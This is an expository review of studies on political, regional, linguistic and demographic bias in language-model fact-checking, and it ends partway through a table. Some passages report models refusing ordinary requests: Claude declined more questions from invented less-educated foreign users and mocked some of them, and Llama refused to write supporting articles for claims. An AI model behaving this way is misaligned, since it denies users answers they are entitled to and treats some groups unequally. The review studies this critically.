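The idea that a little training text can shift a model's politics holds up well. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of GPT-4.1 on the same 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were in dry academic prose, factually defensible, and passed moderation filters. The right-leaning set moved the model's answers to the right on subjects it never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set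 moved them to the left. A third set with balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, presumably because GPT-4.1 had started out to the left of "balanced". The effect appeared in Gemma-3 as well, and in multiple-choice tests that needed no judge. (Developers can also use training to reduce a slant, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) attempts by rewarding even treatment of paired political requests.)

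In a part of this study that comes close to fact-checking, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine, without changing the content. Training the model on these answers lowered its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on marketing copy for supplements, in which every claim had research support, lowered it to 0.59, and training on outright pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10. The tone of accurate training text can thus make a model worse at correcting falsehoods. This strengthens the suspicion that the style of the truthfulness datasets, and not only their truth, shaped the models that Fulay and colleagues trained.

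*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) compared the verdicts of six model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant using example chats and preferences between answers. The models judged PolitiFact claims posted by invented users. On 552 politically neutral claims, some users described themselves as a "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training made two models based on Llama 3.1 more doubtful of the Republicans relative to the Democrats, by roughly 1 and 2.5 percentage points. It moved a third model, OLMo-2, about 1 point in the opposite direction.

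These shifts are small. Post-training also changed how much the models doubted users with a particular favourite colour, in one case by about 1 point, and at least two of the three party results are no larger than this meaningless drift. AlDahoul and Zaki treat the party results as secondary. So on newer models there is no consistent sign that training turns verdicts against one party. However, these models were given the user's party but not the outlet, while Feng and colleagues varied the political text used in training.

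The firmest result concerns the users' jobs. Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 start from the same raw model but had different post-training, Llama's by Meta and Tülu's with an openly published recipe. Only Tülu became more likely, by a little under 1 percentage point, to call a claim false when a line cook posted it than when an executive did. That exceeds the drift, and the effect also appeared in OLMo-2, which shares much of Tülu's post-training data. There it arose while the model was learning from example chats. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 chats for the cause and found no single source that paired lower-status jobs with doubting replies. To identify the text responsible, someone would have to retrain the model with and without the suspected chats, which nobody has done yet.

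## Experiments that change the wording, the speaker or the evidence

Few outsiders can retrain the commercial models that people use to check claims, but anyone can change one feature of the input and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers usually do this with minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in that feature. For example, a researcher might give a checker the claim "Rents in Leipzig rose by 5% last year" twice, attributed once to a tenants' association and once to a landlords' association, and compare the verdicts.

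The claim is equally true in both versions, so different base rates can't explain a change of verdict, and researchers can spot the change without reference labels. However, a pair doesn't show which verdict is right, and a checker that makes the same mistake on both versions will pass the test. Models' verdicts also vary from run to run, so a good experiment includes a comparison in which nothing meaningful changes.

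### Loaded words in German claims

Politicians often choose words that carry a judgement, such as "dirt slingers" for coal-fired power stations. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether such words affect verdicts. They collected German words that soften or sharpen a more neutral term, and had GPT-4o mini generate 450 more word pairs. Then they searched news articles, tweets and fact-checked claims for sentences containing one of the words, and swapped in its counterpart. They kept a sentence pair only if two annotators agreed that the swap left the facts unchanged, which reduced 3,677 pairs to 930.

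Five annotators labelled the political direction of each swap and whether either word was judgemental, meaning it contains an opinion. For example, replacing "social contributions" with "mandatory contributions" shifts the wording to the right and introduces a judgemental word, while replacing "recession" with "growth pause" shifts it to the right without introducing one.

Six models judged both versions of every claim "True" or "False", three times each. Jakob and colleagues then estimated how much a judgemental word and a political shift each changed the chance that a model would call the new version true. This table applies their estimates to a claim that would otherwise have a 50% chance:

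| Model | With a judgemental new word | With a right-shifted word in place of a left-shifted one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 11% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 36% |

The effect of judgemental words is statistically significant for all six models, while the effect of political leaning is significant only for the two Llamas. Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgemental wording matters more than political leaning. For Llama 4 Maverick, though, the two effects are about equal when political leaning is compared from left to right. The published coefficients measure only the shift from neutral to right, which is half that distance.

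An average can also hide opposite leanings. The overall result for o4-mini is close to 50%, but the model significantly favoured left-wing wording on social topics and leaned towards right-wing wording on economic ones.

The comparison between the two effects is not entirely fair, because the annotators barely agreed on political direction (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22) and random labeling errors make a real effect look smaller. Most of the annotators were also on the economic left, according to a questionnaire they filled in.

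It's also unclear whether doubting a loaded claim is a mistake. The claim that "dirt slingers" supply a fifth of the country's electricity combines a figure with an insult, and a model that may answer only "True" or "False" can't accept the figure and reject the insult. Some pairs on the word list, such as "climate change" and "weather anomalies", are hardly synonyms. If the annotators approved swaps that changed a claim's meaning, the verdict should sometimes change too.

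Even a checker with no political preference could wrongly flag more true claims from one party's supporters if they use more loaded words and the checker is more likely to rate claims containing those words as false.

A test based on logic avoids the problem of shifting meanings. In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In one argument, Nikki Haley is a better politician than Kamala Harris because Haley is a Republican, Harris is a Democrat, and every Republican is a better politician than every Democrat. The last premise is absurd, but the conclusion follows from it, and still follows if the politicians and parties are swapped. If the last premise says "taller" instead of "better", the conclusion doesn't follow in either version.

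Gubelmann and Karray made 3,216 English test items from such patterns, along with a German set about Swiss politics. The 16 model configurations they tested often made mistakes and generally favoured the left. In English, this lean persisted in every experimental setting. Swapping the parties in these arguments can't change the right answer, so the results are better evidence than *PolBiX* that politics can distort a judgement. But some of the other arguments are less evenly matched, because the right-leaning ones cite immigration and foreign policy while the left-leaning ones cite abortion and healthcare. The test also doesn't measure how well a model checks facts, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion.

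### Statements by "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, left the text alone and changed its supposed author. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 statements each on 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions:

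- no author
- "a person"
- a person from China, from France or from the United States
- an unnamed language model
- each of the four models by name

The experiment produced 192,000 ratings. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at about 6 percentage points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and under 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

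Germani and Spitale call this anti-Chinese bias, but in one of their examples the low rating seems to reflect something more specific, a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when described as "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese individual should be expected to support the One-China Principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China.

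The results on the war in Gaza also fit this reading. DeepSeek's agreement rose by about 1 point for a Chinese author and fell by about 1.5 points for an American one, whereas a general bias against Chinese people would have lowered the Gaza ratings for a Chinese author too. But these shifts are tiny, and DeepSeek may treat Taiwan as a special case. Its agreement with one pro-independence statement was 50% with no author named, but its agreement with a very similar statement was 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author.

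### Dislike of a speaker, or a poor fit

To separate bias against a speaker from a reaction to a mismatch between speaker and text, a researcher needs at least two speakers and two texts. Loi ran such a test in 2026, after publicly registering the plan. It used six short arguments, one on each side of American AI policy, Germany's public debt limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Each argument appeared under different names in separate requests, so that a model could not compare the versions. Loi collected 2,976 usable ratings of argument strength from GPT-4o, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and an evaluation system called Jev.

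The clearest result comes from GPT-6 Sol. The two sources were CODEPINK, a left-wing American anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a student organisation. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The civil-rights argument scored 0.742 under CODEPINK's name and 0.721 under the College Republicans'. If GPT-6 Sol had taken 0.280 off everything under CODEPINK's name, the argument would have scored 0.721 − 0.280 = 0.441 there. The civil-rights argument may well be the better one, but that would raise its score under both names and not change the difference between them.

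Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the name depends on the text:

−0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

An interaction of zero would mean the name had the same effect on both arguments. This one is more than a quarter of the scale. Most people don't expect an anti-war group to argue for national security, so a poor fit between speaker and position is a natural explanation.

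But other explanations are possible. A model might rate CODEPINK as less expert on security than on civil rights, or treat the attribution as probably false. A bias against a source that affects only weaker arguments could also produce much the same table, since the civil-rights argument scored well under both names. Loi also found an interaction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two German sources, the far-right AfD and the youth wing of a pro-business party, that were supposed to be on the same side of the debt debate. An equal penalty for every source that argues against its own side can't explain that interaction.

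Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol each showed an interaction larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair. Every argument appeared with a name, so the test can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered scores or the College Republicans' name raised them.

Germani and Spitale measured agreement, and Loi measured the strength of arguments. Neither tested whether a name changes a verdict of true or false. A model might rate an argument lower because of who makes it and still correctly judge whether its claims are true.

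Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found a similar pattern when three current models graded four of his own texts under six filenames, including "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". The models gave 10,944 marks, each out of 10. On average, "Chen" scored at most about 0.05 points lower than "Sergey". With Gemini 4 Argon, though, the average hid larger differences in opposite directions, as "Chen" scored 0.24 points higher on one text and 0.35 lower on another.

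### The race and gender of an author

Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, came closer to testing verdicts, because they had models grade solutions to maths and programming problems as right or wrong. The prompt described the student who had supposedly written the solution, for example "Camila, Ethnicity: Hispanic". The models also scored essays from 1 to 6. For comparison, the researchers switched between meaningless placeholders such as "XXXXX" and "[NAME]". This is how often a grade changed for an identical answer:

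| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, different race | 17% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Maths, different placeholder | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, different race | 14% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Programming, different placeholder | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Essays, different race | 17% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Essays, different placeholder | 0% | 0% | 13% | 3% |

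The placeholders are the most useful part of the design because they show how often judgements change when the label means nothing. GPT-4o changed its judgement of one maths solution in six when the labels gave a race, but placeholders produced about half as many changes, so race can't explain all of them. Race usually had more effect than the placeholders, except on Gemini's essay scores. The essay percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30, in which a single essay moves the result by 3 points.

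The table counts any change between any two groups, so it shows that grading is unstable but not which groups are graded lower. The strongest consistent preference was in the essays, where the models tended to give Hispanic authors higher scores than Asian authors for the same text. Gender had less effect, with a slight preference for women.

In a second test, the models saw one right and one wrong answer and had to guess which student had written each. GPT-3.5 attributed 82% of the correct answers in one set of maths problems to the white student. Across models, Black students were the least likely to be credited with correct maths and programming answers. When the options named the races directly, only GPT-4o ever refused to guess, in 14% of the maths cases and 28% of the programming cases.

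These guesses show that the models associate race with ability, but a fact-checker never has to guess a claimant's race from whether the claim is true. The grading test is more like fact-checking, and its effects were smaller, though they seem harder to remove. Asking for written reasons generally reduced the bias in the guesses but had almost no effect on the grades.

### The person who asks

A chatbot may also have information about the user, from the conversation or from stored memories. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and SciQ, with a short biography of an invented user placed before each question.

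On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. On the science questions in SciQ, the drops were smaller and less consistent, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop for less educated users.

Country mattered less for well-educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for American, Iranian and Chinese users, while Claude did significantly worse for Iranians on both sets of questions. When users had little education, almost every model was less accurate, whichever country they came from. Claude was also less accurate for women than for men on TruthfulQA.

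Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which count against accuracy. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused some users' questions on subjects such as nuclear power and the September 11 attacks but answered the same questions for others. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Claude's reply to one such user was that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

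These models are two years old, so the results may be weak evidence about current ones. The more recent experiment by AlDahoul and Zaki also varied details about the user, but it measured suspicion of claims rather than the accuracy of answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues on the leading models of late 2026.

### Questions in dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' answers to the same questions in standard American English and in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy was 5 to 16 percentage points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 7 to 20 points lower on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

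Those figures overstate the effect because they count only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions could only go down, and a model that sometimes changes its answers would show a drop even if the wording stayed the same. Accuracy also fell across all questions, but by less.

*EnDive* (2025) reports smaller drops for a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose accuracy on BoolQ fell from about 92% to 88% in both African American and Singaporean English. On the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 87% of a set of programming problems in Chicano English but only 74% in standard English. It's hard to see why dialect would help with programming, so perhaps the rewriting made some of the problems clearer. If so, rewriting could also explain some of the drops elsewhere.

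A claim written in dialect could cause a fact-checker's search to miss the right document, or its model to misread the claim. *Lost in the Request* (2026) separates these two problems for software agents that answer requests about a user's email. The agents still did worse on dialect requests when they had found the right message, so better search alone would not close the gap. The study rewrote the requests to use each dialect's grammatical features as often as linguists have ever documented, which it calls a deliberate worst case. Most dialect speakers write much closer to the standard.

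None of these tests used claims from fact-checkers. Based on the results, dialect probably reduces a checker's accuracy, but by how much is unknown for real posts.

### A slanted search for evidence

A checker that searches for documents might be less affected by what it learned in training, unless the search itself is slanted. HerO bases its search on imaginary fact-checking articles that a language model writes, so Bakke and Heggelund could slant the search by changing the instructions for those articles. They ran 500 *AVeriTeC* claims through the system with three instructions, which asked for articles supporting the claim, articles refuting it, and balanced articles. The language model was the small Llama 3.1 8B.

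The instructions had a large effect on the search. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two sets of documents by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones. They conclude that about half of the documents were unique to each search, but that is slightly too high. Suppose two searches find 100 documents each and share s of them:

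s / (200 − s) = 0.42, so s ≈ 59

About 41 of each 100 documents therefore differed between the two most distinct searches, and about 28 between the two most similar.

The verdicts changed much less. With the standard instruction, HerO labelled 334 of the 500 claims "refuted" and 142 "supported". With the supporting search, it labelled 20 fewer claims "refuted" and 20 more "supported", a shift of 4 percentage points. The other two searches changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points.

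Documents in general still mattered a great deal. Llama chose "not enough evidence" for 235 claims when it answered from memory and for 12 when it had documents. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31% of claims.

The slant may have had so little effect on the verdicts because different documents can contain the same facts, and because the search could only choose from web pages already collected for these claims. On the open web, a slanted search might find much worse material. The top few documents may also overlap more than the rest, as in one example that Bakke and Heggelund trace through the system.

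That example also shows a weakness in their measure. The claim was that the politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud, and its reference label is "refuted". The refuting and balanced searches led to "refuted", the supporting search to "conflicting evidence", and the standard one to "not enough evidence". Changes like these can cancel out in the totals, for example if ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the opposite way. The small shifts therefore show that the slant hardly changed the overall mix of verdicts, but verdicts on individual claims may have been less stable.

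The experiment also revealed an unintended bias in Llama, which sometimes refused to write in support of a claim, such as the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to support them, but for only 2 when told to refute them. HerO writes eight articles per claim, and only about 5% of all the supporting articles were refusals, so it usually still had a supporting article to search with. A system that writes only one article could lose its search for supporting evidence entirely. That would do little harm if the claim is absurd, but it could also happen with a true claim that sounds dangerous.

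### Models with a political persona

A model told to answer as a conservative, a nurse or a young mother might take on that person's biases. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which personas biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning, the human tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants. Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political party and a gender, and Cho and colleagues gave them an occupation and a goal.

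Personas don't always have this effect, as the nearly identical ratings from the simulated annotators of Costabile and colleagues show.

Pate and colleagues asked whether models show motivated reasoning when they are not assigned a persona. They gave ten models the texts and questions from four experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one experiment, participants read about a 2007 energy law and gave their opinion of it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards moved closer to their party's position. The researchers then compared how people's and models' opinions varied across the conditions. On their measure, 1 means that both rank the conditions in the same order and 0 means no relation.

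The results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only 3 of the 22 comparisons were significantly above zero. The models did not react to these cues as people do. This offers only limited reassurance, because a model without a persona has no party loyalty but can still have a fixed lean that doesn't depend on such cues, like the one Gubelmann and Karray found.

The other 18 comparisons are missing because the model too often failed to answer in at least one condition. Claude 4.5 Haiku is missing from all four experiments.

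### Refusals that nobody scores

Leaving out refusals can hide the differences a test is meant to find. Suppose a checker gets 100 claims from each of two countries. It answers all of the first country's claims but refuses 40 of the second's, and 90% of its answers are right for each country. A researcher who drops the refusals will report 90% accuracy for both countries, even though the checker gave 90 correct verdicts for the first and only 54 for the second.

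In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a general test of bias. They asked about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example how the model would feel about renting a room to them. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

The researchers then passed the refusals to seven automated tools for measuring bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. None detected the problem. The judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contains "can", which the software found in "I can't".

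Refusals are easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, Llama used a curly apostrophe in 20 of its refusals to North Korean prompts, and the original search pattern did not recognise these. Missing them would have reduced the refusal ratio between the two nationalities from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its scores for completed answers.

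### Answer formats and artificial prompts

The *PolBiX* experiment told models to answer only "True" or "False", even if it was difficult to decide. o4-mini still gave no valid answer to 21% of the prompts, and Llama 4 Maverick to 15%. Jakob and colleagues suggest that such refusals may reflect sensible caution about claims that lack context. If the models had been allowed to answer "not enough evidence", some of these refusals would have counted as valid verdicts.

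A true-or-false verdict also distorts the size of an effect. A model set to give its most probable answer will print "True" if it gives that answer a probability of 51%, and "False" if a loaded word lowers the probability to 49%. That small change reverses the verdict, while a drop from 95% to 55% doesn't affect it. Finer scales don't entirely solve this. In Popov's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could give any mark from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, but three marks made up 76% of its replies.

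Many of the prompts are also unlike anything a real checker would receive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Real posts rarely come labelled "a person from China", and CODEPINK never made the national-security argument that Loi attributed to it. A model that treats such an attribution as suspicious may be reacting to how odd the test is.

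Even the way a document reaches the model can reverse a result. In Popov's main experiment, the prompt text included the filename, and Claude scored one of the documents 0.69 points higher when the filename listed Claude as the author. When Popov repeated the test in a different set-up, with the text still in the prompt, the two scores were nearly equal. When the document was uploaded as a file, the version with Claude's name scored 0.28 points lower.

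## Comparisons with professional fact-checkers, by region, language and party

Pairs of claims that differ by only one word or name (minimal pairs) show what can change a verdict, but not how often a checker gets real claims wrong. To estimate that, researchers give a system claims that professionals have already judged, count how often the verdicts match, and compare the results across groups. This method has two weaknesses that minimal pairs avoid. Claims from Kenya and Canada differ in much more than their origin, and matching the professionals' verdicts counts as being correct, so any bias in those verdicts also biases the score.

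### Six regions

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison by region. It uses 600 claims, 100 each from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. Half the claims in each region are true, so different base rates can't explain a gap between regions. The researchers count Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South and the rest as the Global North, though they note that Asia-Pacific includes countries from both.

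Mirza and colleagues' main results cover the 300 claims from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 judged 88% of the northern claims and 75% of the southern ones correctly. For the June version, the figures were 83% and 67%, and accuracy on African claims fell from 64% to 48%, a difference of eight claims out of 50. That drop may not reflect a loss of knowledge about Africa, because across all regions the June version answered "unclear" for 42 of the 150 true claims, up from 9, and they count "unclear" as a wrong answer.

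Several of the same researchers later ran a larger test. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, replaced 48 unusable claims and put all 600 to three newer models under three conditions. The model saw either the claim alone, the claim plus a tool for looking up Wikipedia articles, or the claim plus the very article it came from. This is the accuracy for the claim alone and with Wikipedia:

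| | GPT-4o, alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, alone | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43% | 19% | 66% | 24% | 67% | 58% |
| Latin America | 60% | 25% | 82% | 40% | 83% | 82% |
| Middle East | 63% | 26% | 85% | 38% | 76% | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 42% | 87% | 46% | 84% | 85% |
| Europe | 76% | 33% | 92% | 69% | 87% | 87% |
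| North America | 75% | 52% | 97% | 74% | 96% | 93% |
| Global South | 55% | 23% | 78% | 34% | 75% | 72% |
| Global North | 75% | 42% | 92% | 63% | 89% | 88% |

With the right article in front of them, all three models scored between 97% and 100% in every region.

Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia widened the gap between North and South. In percentage points, the gap clearly widened only for Claude, from 14 to 29. It grew from 14 to 16 for Llama and stayed at 19 for GPT-4o.

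### Why looking things up lowered the scores

It seems odd that a model should do worse with an encyclopedia than without one. The counts of each type of answer, over all 600 claims, explain most of it:

| | "Unclear" | Wrong verdicts | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claim alone | 184 | 26 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 396 | 7 | 97% |
| Claude, claim alone | 49 | 42 | 92% |
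| Claude, Wikipedia | 285 | 24 | 92% |
| Llama, claim alone | 7 | 100 | 83% |
| Llama, Wikipedia | 24 | 95 | 84% |

With Wikipedia, the models gave fewer wrong verdicts, but GPT-4o and Claude declined to answer far more often. Coelho and colleagues describe these two models as worse than random guessing, which is harsh because tossing a coin for each claim would give about 300 wrong verdicts, and Claude gave 24.

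Claude's extra refusals fell mainly on claims from the Global South. With Wikipedia, it judged 102 of the 300 southern claims correctly. It gave wrong verdicts on at most 24 of the other 198, so it answered "unclear" for at least 174. It judged 189 of the 300 northern claims correctly, so it answered "unclear" for at most 111.

The likely reason is that the searches found nothing. The tool fetches a Wikipedia article, or one section of it, by name, and Wikipedia rarely mentions viral rumours or routine news stories. In one printed example, GPT-4o checks quotes attributed to Vladimir Putin that mock rich Africans. It requests sections of Putin's article called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia", neither of which exists, then reads "Public image" and answers "false". After the same search, a more cautious model might have answered that the evidence was missing, even if it could have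 answered from memory. Wikipedia covers Africa and Asia more thinly, so more searches would fail for claims about those regions.

Claude's results fit this explanation well. Its accuracy fell by 23 points in both Europe and North America, and by 41 to 47 points everywhere else, including Asia-Pacific. GPT-4o's results do not fit, because its largest drop was in Europe. Coelho and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

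Whether "unclear" should count as an error depends on who is affected. The verdict doesn't help a Kenyan reader who wants to know if a rumour is true, and Kenyans get it more often than Canadians do. But for a Kenyan who posted a true claim, "unclear" is better than "false". Forcing a model to guess would not be a good substitute. When Mirza and colleagues made the older GPT models choose "true" or "false" for claims they had labelled unclear, the models did much worse than on the claims they had originally labelled true or false.

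### What the regional gap measures

In both studies, every false claim came from the fact-checking service of AFP, a French news agency, and every true claim came from a highly ranked newspaper in the region. A model could therefore do fairly well just by distinguishing the style of a rumour from that of a newspaper. The near-perfect scores with the right article are even less informative, because that article was a fact-check whenever the claim was false and an ordinary news story whenever it was true. A model could work out the answer from the article's format alone.

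Mirza and colleagues found that the GPT models they tested hardly ever called a true claim false, and they suggest this is because the newspaper stories behind those claims were in the models' training data.

This flaw exists in all six regions, so it doesn't create a regional gap by itself, but it could affect the gap's size. A true story in a large American newspaper has probably been repeated on hundreds of other sites, while one in a Ghanaian newspaper may appear on only one. The American false claims that AFP checked may also have been national controversies, and the African ones local rumours. The studies would then be comparing well-known claims with obscure ones. That would still disadvantage African users, but a checker might do just as badly on an obscure rumour from rural Ohio. Matching claims by the number of web pages that mention them could test this.

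Most wrong verdicts were false claims called true. Llama, for example, called 89 of the 300 false claims true when it saw only the claim, but called only 11 true claims false. The published counts of these errors combine all regions. If the same pattern holds within each region, the regional gap means that more false rumours go undetected in the Global South, with little extra risk that true claims there are called false.

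### Thirty languages

The regional tests used English claims, some of them translated, so the models' weakness in other languages can't explain the gap. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) kept claims in their original languages. They collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages, with verdicts from recognised fact-checking organisations, and asked five models to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" from memory.

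GPT-3.5 was wrong about 50% of the Serbian claims, 46% of the Arabic and 42% of the Polish, but only 17% of the German and 12.5% of the Dutch. A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the differences, because there is a lot of Arabic and Polish text online.

Both the claims and the fact-checkers differ between languages. Saju and colleagues counted "half true" and "misleading" as false, and did not balance true and false claims within each language. Suppose fact-checkers working in one language write mostly about viral hoaxes, and 95% of the claims they check are false, while those working in another check politicians, and 60% are false. A program that understood neither language and always answered "false" would be 95% accurate in the first and 60% accurate in the second.

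A comparison over time suggests that something like this did affect the scores. Mirza and colleagues used balanced labels and found that GPT models did much worse on claims made after their training data ended, as one would expect. Saju and colleagues found the reverse, with GPT-3.5 scoring 66% on older claims and 80% on newer ones. The newer claims came mostly from a different collection, so perhaps more of them were false. Saju and colleagues suggest instead that the models judge claims partly by tone and plausibility.

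They also ran a regression that adjusts for a claim's label, its age and whether it is worded as a fact or an opinion. GPT-3.5 made about twice as many errors on claims worded as facts. After these adjustments, the odds of a correct verdict were still 57% lower in Arabic than in English, 50% lower in Italian and 42% lower in Polish. Serbian had the highest raw error rate, but the paper does not list it among the significant results. Language, or something that goes with it, therefore seems to matter, but the raw error rates are a poor guide to which languages are most affected.

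The ranking here also depends on how missing verdicts are scored. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but that figure excludes the 43% of claims on which it gave no verdict. It judged 42% of all the claims correctly, while the older GPT-3.5 judged 58% correctly. GPT-3.5 would have ranked first under Coelho and colleagues' method.

The collection probably understates the problem in smaller languages. Saju and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove claims that could not be checked from the text alone, and a model that misreads a Khmer claim may well discard it as uncheckable. They also dropped every language with fewer than 100 claims, and none of the remaining 30 is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

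### Poor translation or missing evidence

Low accuracy in Swahili could mean that a model understands Swahili badly, or that it understands the claim but has no facts about it. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, built a test that helps to separate the two. It covers English and ten African languages, and has two parts:

- The health part has 848 claims about documents from the World Health Organization. Annotators wrote the claims in English, and translators put both the claims and the documents into all ten African languages.
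- The culture and news part has about 810 claims per language. Native speakers wrote them from local Wikipedia articles and news reports, so each language has different claims.

No professional fact-checkers judged these claims. The labels say only whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. This is how often GPT-5.2 chose the right label when it had the document:

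| | Translated health claims | Native culture and news claims |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 98% |
| Amharic | 87% | 84% |
| Swahili | 85% | 71% |
| Twi | 79% | 92% |
| Wolof | 77% | 71% |
| Average of all ten African languages | 83% | 80% |

The health claims have the same content in every language, so they isolate the effect of language, apart from any translation errors. The average gap between English and the African languages is 6 points, ranging from 1 point for Amharic to 11 for Wolof. For Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, the average gap is 19 points. Understanding a language is therefore still a problem, but a smaller one for better models.

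For native claims the gap is 18 points, but the results for single languages make it doubtful that local subjects are the cause. GPT-5.2 did 20 points better in Twi than in Swahili on the native claims, even though it did better in Swahili on the health claims and a large collection of web pages has almost a hundred times as much text in Swahili. Perhaps the Twi annotators wrote easier claims, or the Swahili labels contain more mistakes. In either case, scores on claims that different people wrote can't be compared directly across languages.

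Azime and colleagues also tested how well embedding models find evidence for a claim, by turning texts into lists of numbers and ranking documents by how close their numbers are to the claim's. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. When the search covered only health documents in the language of the claim, the strongest model scored 0.63 in English and an average of 0.42 in the African languages. When the search also had to find the same documents in other languages, scores fell by roughly 50 to 70%. A checker that relies on such a search would often miss an English document that settles a claim in Yoruba.

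A model can also score very low for reasons unrelated to language or evidence. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, labelled 34% of the African-language health claims correctly even with the relevant sentences marked, which is no better than guessing among three labels. With three worked examples, its score rose to 77%, and its English score rose from 33% to 92%, so it had probably misunderstood the task.

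These tests suggest that missing facts are a bigger handicap than weak language skills, at least for the strongest models. Working from memory, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama trailed by 14 to 19 points on southern claims in English. GPT-5.2 trailed by only 6 points when it had a document in an African language to read. The comparison is rough because the models and claims differ, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2.

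### Agreement with PolitiFact

For American politics, the largest recent comparison is by DeVerna and colleagues, who ran 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels or say that they lacked information. Some worked from memory, some could search the web, and all of them were also tested with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The table gives the accuracy of six models:

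| | Memory | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
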